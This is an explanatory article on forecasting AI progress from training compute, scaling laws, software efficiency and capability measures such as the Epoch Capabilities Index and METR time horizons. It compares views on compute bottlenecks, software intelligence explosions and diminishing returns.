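# Open questions about compute, AI capabilities and timelines

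## Compute, effective compute and the measured trends

Compute-based forecasting predicts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from the amount of computation used to build AI models. A forecaster measures how fast that amount has grown, extrapolates the growth, and estimates what models built with that much computation could do. The result is a date by which models would reach some milestone, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most cognitive work. The method is attractive because computation can be counted, while capability has no agreed unit, and because computation has grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate for more than a decade. Forecasters disagree about how to get from an amount of computation to a date.

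Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two real numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. For a language model, this covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and successful behaviour is reinforced. Some sources count only pre-training. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four to six), or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

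Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A model uses more of it when it reasons at length before replying. Experiment compute is the computation a laboratory uses to test ideas, separate from its final training runs. For example, a team might test a new architecture by training small models with and without it and comparing the results. Inference and experiments use the same kind of chips as final training runs, so the number of chips in the world does not by itself determine the size of the largest training run.

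Most published figures for training compute are estimates, because the leading companies seldom disclose them. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, described how Epoch makes these estimates in Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch's researchers guessed how many chips Google had used and for how long. They also calculated how much compute earlier models would have needed to match its test scores. The two methods gave similar answers, around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Sevilla said could be off by a factor of five. An error of that size on one model equals a year of growth on the trend, but it affects the slope much less because the trend spans four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Epoch also dates each model by its public release, and Sevilla expected the models that companies were testing internally to be two or even four times larger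 than the public ones.

### Scaling laws

What gives compute its place in forecasting is a regularity that researchers call a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute, size and data. The error in question is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In its simplest form the law reads:

L(C) = E + k · C^(−γ)

Here L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the irreducible term, the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because the next word in a text cannot be predicted with certainty. The other term falls as a power of compute. The exponent γ determines how fast it falls, and k is a constant that depends on the architecture and the data.

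In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that language models' loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* after training more than 400 models. They modelled loss as the sum of an irreducible term and separate terms for model size and data, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla outperformed its predecessor, Gopher, with the same training compute and a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Later writers treat this rebalancing as an early case of getting better performance from a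 fixed amount of compute.

The exponents are small, so reducing the loss takes large increases in compute. With γ = 0.15, close to the value implied by the 2022 fit when a developer splits compute well between model size and data, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 29%. Halving it takes roughly a hundred times the compute, or nearly three years of growth at the recent rate, and each further halving takes another factor of a hundred. Under this law, a developer therefore gets steady improvement only if its compute grows exponentially. The formula also doesn't relate loss to practical abilities, such as the value of L at which a model can debug a program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, judges scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range of extrapolation and points to cases where the simple form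 breaks down.

### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Many sources call it algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, so a model reaches the same capability with less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Sevilla gave an example in the interview with Filan. The researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost around $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. Cheaper hardware, at the 35% a year that Sevilla quoted, accounts for a factor of four or five. The remaining factor of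 about thirty implies that efficiency doubled each year, though this is based on one small model and rough cost figures.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen base year, so it combines the two sources of growth in one number. If software efficiency triples every year and the base year is 2023, a model trained in 2026 on 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer with 2023 methods would have needed 27 times as much computation to match it. Effective compute replaces C in the scaling law.

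The growth rates multiply too. If training compute grows 5 times a year and software efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year. Calculating each factor's share of that growth requires logarithms, which can be added. A factor of 5 is 0.70 orders of magnitude and a factor of 3 is 0.48, for a total of 1.18, so compute supplies 59% of the growth. If software efficiency grows 10 times a year instead, effective compute grows 50 times a year, or 1.70 orders of magnitude, and compute's share drops to 41%. Sevilla made the same point about using logarithms to Filan, who had compared compute growth of 4 times a year with hardware gains of 35% a year and asked whether the first was 12 times the second. In orders of magnitude, it is five times the second, at 0.6 a year against about 0.12.

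Sevilla estimated in 2024 that software progress multiplies effective compute by about 3 a year. The later Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about 10 for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, compute's share of the growth in effective compute falls from 70% to 29%. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10 as a conservative figure. They use the same software rate as the 15-fold example, so 11.25 is lower than 15 only because they have compute growing 3.75 times a year, compared with 5 times in Epoch AI's account.

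The relative contributions of training compute and software matter most if one of them stalls. Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15 times a year, the milestone is 2.6 years away. If training compute stopped growing and software continued alone at 3 times a year, it would be 6.3 years away. If software grows 10 times a year instead, the milestone is 1.8 years away with continued growth in training compute and 3.0 years away without it.

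This arithmetic assumes that the two factors are independent in two senses. First, a software improvement gives the same efficiency gain at every scale of training, so the old and new curves on the graph run parallel. In the formula, it can multiply C but not change γ. Second, software keeps improving at the same pace when compute stops growing. Researchers have given reasons to doubt both assumptions. If either is false, 59% and 41% still describe the past arithmetic, but they don't show how much progress would be lost if compute stopped growing.

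### Two measures of capability

The other axis of the graph needs a number as well, and forecasters mostly take it from one of two sources.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch fits from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. One benchmark is of little use over long periods, since models soon reach its ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore stitched benchmarks together with the equation:

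score = σ(α(c − d))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The first fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every c and d, or if the scale is stretched and α shrunk to match. Epoch AI's published table lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at exactly 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, models can be compared by the difference in points between them, but not by percentages such as "10% more capable".

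A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The time horizon has a more tangible unit, the working time of a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures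 task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of newcomers to the project, who are slower than people who know the code.

| Trend | Rate | Period | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times a year | since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
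| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | since September 2024 | Epoch AI, data of September 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | doubles every 196 days | since 2019 | METR (2026), January |
| 50% time horizon | doubles every 131 days | since 2023 | METR, January 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | doubles every 89 days | since 2024 | METR, January 2026 |

METR computed the figures in the horizon rows before March 2026, when it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Part of the apparent acceleration also depends on which tasks are in the suite. For the period since 2024, METR got a doubling time of 109 days with its older set of tasks and 89 days with the newer one. Only 5 of the 31 tasks in the newer set that take a human eight hours or more have measured human times; the rest rely on estimates. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon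 trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and the next, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times are therefore safer to use than the horizons, but neither is safe at the top of the range, since METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe measurement as increasingly difficult.

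The ECI's linear rise is mostly consistent with the time horizon's exponential growth. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so a fixed number of points corresponds to a fixed number of doublings in the time horizon.

### From compute to a date

A forecaster can argue that training compute will keep growing, and that effective compute will grow faster because better software multiplies the effect of that compute. The forecaster can add that capability rises with effective compute along a curve that past models have followed, and that the milestone lies at some level on that curve. There is an open question about each of these claims.

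Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. Its dashboard shows the cost of training now rising by a factor of about 3.5 a year. It is unclear how long investors, chip factories and power supplies can sustain this growth.

The rate of software progress is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 50, and so is its cause. Software progress also needs growing compute if laboratories find better methods mainly by running large experiments, but it may not if good researchers, human or automated, can manage with fewer experiments. Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development depend on which of these is true.

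Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how capability might grow as effective compute grows exponentially. It might grow only linearly, which would make progress slow, or in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially. They regard a definitive answer as impossible. The answer depends partly on the measure, since the same models show linear progress in ECI points and exponential progress in hours of human work, and nobody has shown which measure better tracks usefulness. It is also unclear whether compute used for reinforcement learning or inference raises capability at the same rate as pre-training compute did. Epoch AI's analysis found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.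 The headline trend in training compute shows no matching jump, but whether capability has really started to grow faster than compute is a separate question.

A forecaster also has to assume that AGI, or the automation of some kind of work, arrives at a particular level of effective compute, ECI score or time horizon, and no measurement determines that level. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That would put their 50% horizon on real research work at a few hours at most, whereas horizons measured on METR's suite had already reached its 16-hour limit in May. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI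 are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that forecasts built on benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. The two sets of figures differ in tasks, models and how the human work was timed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but METR's caveats would lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

If a milestone requires ten times more effective compute than a forecaster assumed, it arrives about ten months later than forecast when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about seven months later when it grows 50-fold.

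## Three views of what drives AI progress

Training compute and software have both multiplied effective compute, and forecasters have to judge what would happen to one if the other stalled. Some researchers hold that compute is the main driver and that most software gains depend on it. Others expect software to become the main driver once AI does much of the research. A more sceptical group stresses that each equal step in capability costs a multiple of the last, so progress must slow when spending can no longer keep multiplying. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues separately that language models are the wrong method at any scale.

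### Compute leads

The fullest statement of this view is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI argues that capabilities advance because developers use more compute for training and inference, and that better algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers use even more compute. Its examples include the Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and pre-training on large amounts of text, both general methods that use large amounts of compute. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, drew a similar lesson in 2019 from seventy years of AI research.

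Epoch AI gives reasons to think that algorithms and data are not scarcer than compute, though they could be. Several leading researchers expect advanced AI to need new algorithms, but they expect people to find them faster than companies can build the hardware. Public text and other data, such as images, should last a few more years. Developers can also use compute to generate data for reasoning training, so they can partly make up for a shortage of human writing with more chips.

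If compute is the limiting input, its growth can be used to forecast AI progress. Epoch AI expects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models at the time of its forecast, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion. It then extrapolates scores on existing benchmarks, assuming that once models start to improve at a task, scaling up usually improves them further in a predictable way.

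Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, argues that some software progress depends on growth in training compute. Some changes in method are scale-dependent, meaning that they improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Suppose a new architecture cuts the compute needed by a factor of two in small runs and a factor of twenty in large ones. A laboratory that adopts it and then enlarges its runs every year will record rising efficiency every year, even if nobody invents anything after the first year. If its runs stopped growing, that part of its software progress would stop too. In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho objects that existing models of AI-driven research leave this out. In these models, software progress comes from research effort, sometimes together with experiment compute, so they probably overstate what automated researchers could achieve with training compute held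 fixed.

Compute also limits the search for new methods. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as observing that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A laboratory may therefore have plenty of ideas but lack the compute to find out which ones work. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing past advances and running some small tests. Economists make the point more generally by treating compute and research labour as inputs that can only partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example, assuming a particular degree of substitution, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers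 would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

Epoch AI, which holds this view, calls the role of algorithms a key uncertainty and says capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck. It doesn't claim to know how much compute general intelligence needs, or whether scale would be enough. When models still score no better than chance on a task, nobody can tell how much more compute they would need to start improving. Epoch AI also names substantial automation of research as one of the more credible reasons the trends might break.

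Ho concedes that the argument from scale-dependence applies less well to gains from better data. Automated researchers might make rapid progress just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Capabilities have also risen over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data probably explains this. Ho also believes that earlier studies underestimated the speed of software progress, which makes runaway progress look more likely than those studies implied. Ho still expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

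If a laboratory held its training compute flat for several years and its best models kept improving at the old pace, that would be strong evidence against this view. A model that matched one from the previous year with less training compute would be much weaker evidence. Developers often make such models by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, and the usual estimates of the small model's training compute leave out the compute used to train the larger one. As Ho points out, distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but it doesn't let the developer reach a higher level.

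### Software can take over

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better software, which makes it better at research, and progress accelerates on the same hardware. In their account, this does not require a sudden leap in capability, because ordinary improvements would be enough if they fed back strongly enough into the research.

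Eth and Davidson start from the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. The compute that trains a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expect the number to reach many millions within a few years. Once a model can do the whole job of an AI researcher, its developer would soon have far more research labour than any company employs today. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months. They suggest, as a rough figure, that the extra labour might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

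Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. It will keep accelerating if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the research effort of the one before, and Eth and Davidson think the historical record suggests this is more likely than not. Even with a weaker feedback loop, progress would be fast. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer than the last, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

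The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a related position using a more detailed simulation. In most runs of its *AI Futures Model* (2025), most of the progress towards AGI comes from software. The group divides AI research into coding and research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results.

The AI Futures Project argues that better research taste can help make up for a shortage of experiment compute. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the project's Eli Lifland said that unlimited coding ability would speed up software research only about 15-fold, because a laboratory that could code anything instantly would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment. The group defines five times better taste as learning as much from one unit of experiment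 compute as others learn from five. If AI taste keeps improving, a fixed number of chips can support a rising rate of discovery, though Lifland accepts that taste has a limit too.

Eth and Davidson answer the same problem differently. They identify two major obstacles: a fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. They think AI researchers could reduce these obstacles as the work progressed, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

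They also acknowledge that the first AI able to do the whole job might be very expensive to run. If it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved. Physical limits would eventually slow progress, and nobody knows how far off they are.

The AI Futures Project describes many of its model's parameters as intuitive guesses. Its earlier model, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research. Correcting this and making other changes pushed its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone do not make progress accelerate, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings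 get faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland told AXRP that the most important number behind such an acceleration is how quickly AI improves at research taste, which essentially nobody has studied publicly.

The view is hard to test in advance because its boldest claim is about a time when AI does all the research. Slow progress before then is only weak evidence against it. The evidence would be much stronger if AI did nearly all the work at a laboratory and software efficiency still grew no faster than it had under human researchers. The view's holders would also have to reconsider if several generations of models became excellent programmers but remained mediocre judges of which experiments to run.

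### Returns diminish

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has worked but emphasizes how much compute it takes. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he discusses a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart plots the model's accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises in a straight line, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Ord finds the same pattern in the GPT series. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each perceptibly better than the model before, and each took about 70 times more compute. When linear gains require exponentially growing resources, computer scientists usually take it as a sign of brute force, or of a problem that the chosen method cannot practically solve.

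The scaling laws allow a more exact version. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Ord defines accuracy, a, as the reciprocal of the loss, which gives:

C = k · a²⁰

Doubling accuracy, which is the same as halving the loss, therefore takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the loss once. Halving it again would take another million times the compute, and he thought a third halving was "probably" out of reach.

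Under the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, halving just the reducible part of the loss takes a hundredfold increase in compute. Ord measures the total loss, and by that measure the 2022 curve is even less favourable, because total loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches the irreducible part.

In Ord's account, software progress does not solve the problem, because it lowers k but does not change the power of 20. Ord assumes that compute grows fourfold each year and that algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years. If spending and hardware stopped growing and algorithms continued to improve at the same pace, it would take more than twelve years.

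These arguments don't commit Ord to predicting an early halt. Ord finds progress over time impressive, though not progress per dollar, and grants that there was a lot of room to increase spending when the scaling laws appeared. A small gain in accuracy might also be worth a great deal of money. If revenue rises fast enough with quality, revenue from each model can pay for the next until developers run short of power, chips or data. Ord also allows that models might become good enough to improve themselves for a while, or that someone might discover an architecture that scales far better. The human mind shows that such an architecture is possible, since it learns without an internet's worth of text. In *Writing*, a list of short essays with summaries, Ord recommends a very broad spread of dates for transformative AI. Another summary on the list extends the worry about cost to reinforcement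 learning, which Ord finds scales much worse than pre-training.

Ord would be wrong about something important if a new method made the curve steeper, so that each tenfold increase in compute yielded a larger gain than before. Ho's argument about scale-dependence implies that this has already happened at least once. The two accounts therefore conflict on whether better algorithms change only the constant or also the exponent. If Ho is right, Ord's outlook is too pessimistic for as long as compute grows, but a halt in compute growth would slow progress more than Ord's arithmetic suggests, because some of the software progress would stop too.

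### The claim that language models are the wrong method

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that a system that learns by predicting text doesn't acquire an adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan well by working out what its actions would lead to. This is his main objection to scaling, rather than its cost. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. He grants that language models are useful, and his objection is compatible with their loss continuing to fall smoothly with compute, but he doesn't think they would reach human-level intelligence at any point on that curve.

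If a language model learned unfamiliar practical tasks about as readily as a person does, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. People might still dispute the result, because developers now combine text prediction with images, reinforcement learning and outside tools. LeCun could credit those additions with the success, while his opponents could call the whole system a language model.

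One of Epoch AI's uncertainties is whether AI will stall near current levels because today's algorithms are not general enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is much less worried about this because he has watched deep learning overcome supposed limits for ten years. He takes two limits seriously: current models need far more data than people do, and they do not keep learning from experience as people do. But he suspects that AI could automate most AI research without overcoming either limit, and that automated researchers would soon find ways to overcome both. If so, LeCun could be right about what language models lack but wrong to infer that human-level AI is far away.

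### Where the views overlap

Few of these people hold only one view. Lifland expects software to drive the fastest scenarios, but told AXRP that growth in compute and research staff will slow considerably in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived, and that this is why the later part of the forecast extends so far. If both could keep growing at recent rates, Lifland would predict significantly earlier dates. Kokotajlo leans towards attributing the faster progress since 2024 to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Companies cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it makes up most of their training compute, so Kokotajlo expects progress to slow back down.

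Epoch AI distinguishes several meanings of the claim that scaling is hitting a wall. It sees little public evidence that the scaling laws have broken down, or that benchmark scores have fallen behind them. It is persuaded that further scaling is getting harder because of the money, data, chips and power involved. That is close to Ord's position, although Epoch AI concludes that none of these limits would clearly stop the growth of training compute before 2030.

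The remaining disagreements are mostly about how much software progress would continue if compute stopped growing, and how much AI researchers could learn from a fixed supply of experiments.

| Question | Compute leads | Software can take over | Returns diminish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does ten times more training compute buy? | Predictable gains on tasks where models have begun to improve | Real gains, but software supplies most of the progress towards AGI | Another step no larger than the last tenfold increase bought |
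| Do reinforcement learning and inference pay off as pre-training did? | Broadly yes, and developers will expand training and inference together | Reinforcement learning gave a boost from 2024 that will probably fade | Reinforcement learning pays off much less well |
| Where does software progress come from? | Largely from better data and from using a few methods at larger scale | From research effort, which AI can increasingly supply | From refinements that make every step cheaper by the same factor |
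| What if training compute stops growing? | Software progress slows as well | Progress slows, unless AI has already taken over the research | Algorithms still improve, but each step in capability takes much longer |
| What if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips? | Progress speeds up until a shortage of compute limits it | Progress speeds up a great deal and may keep accelerating | Models may improve themselves for a while before progress levels off |
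| How long can compute keep multiplying? | Until 2030 at least, if investment continues | Growth slows in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived | Until revenue, power, chips or data fall short |

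## How much capability does more training compute buy?

Forecasters often ask whether capability grows in proportion to compute. The question makes sense only if capability is measured on a scale with a true zero, so that doubling has a meaning. Task length is such a scale, since a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task. ECI scores have an arbitrary zero, so doubling one is meaningless. Benchmark accuracy has a true zero but also a ceiling, so no model can double a score of 60%. The measured effect of ten times more compute therefore depends heavily on the scale chosen.

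### One tenfold increase on four scales

The gain from more training compute looks tiny when measured as loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and their formula gives such a model a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would cut the remaining 0.25 by 29%, lowering the total loss by less than 4%. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

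Ten times more effective compute adds roughly five points on the ECI, though this estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year over that period and software improved threefold, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, and each tenfold increase added about 5 points. If software improved tenfold a year instead, each tenfold increase in effective compute added only 3.5 points. The gain could also be larger than five points. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is far slower growth than fivefold a year. At that slower rate, with software improving threefold a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute added about nine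 points.

A five-point rise in ECI can correspond to a large or a negligible gain on a single benchmark, depending on the benchmark and the model's starting ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). When a model's ECI rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a rise from 120 to 125 would add less than one percentage point on ARC-AGI, because models at that level fail nearly every puzzle.

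When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Ten times more effective compute therefore makes the horizon about twice as long. For the horizon to grow in proportion to effective compute, a tenfold increase would have to add about 17 points. In this example, then, the horizon grows less than proportionally with effective compute. Its growth over time is still exponential because compute and software efficiency have themselves grown exponentially. This is a worked example and not a basis for a forecast, because the rates come from different editions of the index. It also leaves out reasoning training, which has raised scores faster.

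### Why small errors matter on long tasks

Time horizons can lengthen a lot while scores on short tests barely move, because errors compound over a long task. Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

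n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success on each step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, which most people would call saturated, but it makes the tasks the model can complete 50% of the time ten times longer. When errors are rare, this task length, measured in steps, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

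*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate the value of scaling. For its task length to keep doubling at regular intervals, a model's step accuracy would have to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Each gain is about half the last, even though task length doubles every time. The paper adds that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of work an AI can complete may be a better indicator of its economic value than its score on single questions.

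This partly answers Ord, who measured progress by loss and found that it takes extremely large increases in compute. But the scaling law still limits the gain from compounding. If the error on each step fell as slowly as the reducible loss does, by 29% for every tenfold increase in compute, the 50% length would grow by only about 41% each time, and doubling it would take a hundredfold increase. Nobody has shown that step errors follow the loss in this way, and they may fall faster with training aimed at the task.

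Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models carry out longer tasks. To measure execution alone, they removed the need for knowledge and planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and had to answer without reasoning first.

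All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best of them, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models lasted for significantly more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from each family. They also varied only the number of parameters, which is one component of training compute. The result supports the claim that scale improves reliability on long tasks, but it does not show how much a given amount of compute improves it.

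It also shows the formula failing. A model that reaches its 50% point at 15 steps must average about 95.5% accuracy per step, which is well short of near-perfect. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. With an entirely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they inserted more wrong answers into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct record almost perfectly but still made more mistakes after seeing their own. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning.

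Another test measured how many numbers models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models could not add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models differ far more on this test than on most question-answering tests, though the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

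In practice a model can also correct its own mistakes, which the formula rules out. Correction lengthens the tasks a model can complete, while self-conditioning shortens them, so the formula overestimates that length for some tasks and underestimates it for others.

METR's results give a different reason to doubt that steps succeed or fail independently. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks a model knows how to do, as well as on how reliably it gets through many steps. More compute could extend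 the horizon by reducing slips or by adding missing skills, but the step formula describes only the reduction in slips.

A task's length is sometimes a poor guide to its difficulty. In a January note from METR (2026), a lead author on the original time-horizon paper points to SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. He says he still doesn't know why.

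### From loss to particular skills

Forecasters can use a scaling law to predict the next model's loss, but not which skills it will have. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models scored close to zero across a wide range of training compute, while somewhat larger models scored far higher. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked them and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If abilities usually appeared this way, trends in compute would give forecasters little warning of new ones.

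Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit only if every digit is right, so the chance of error compounds across digits as it does across the steps of a long task. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit climbs steadily from 60% to 90%. Its chance of getting a ten-digit answer fully right climbs from 0.6% to 35%, which on a graph looks like a skill appearing suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods.

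The reply makes it less likely that models acquire skills abruptly, but someone who needs a correct sum or a program that runs can't use one that is almost right, such as a sum with nine of its ten digits correct. When only fully correct answers count, the jump in performance is real, and a forecaster can see it coming only by tracking a finer measure that gives partial credit.

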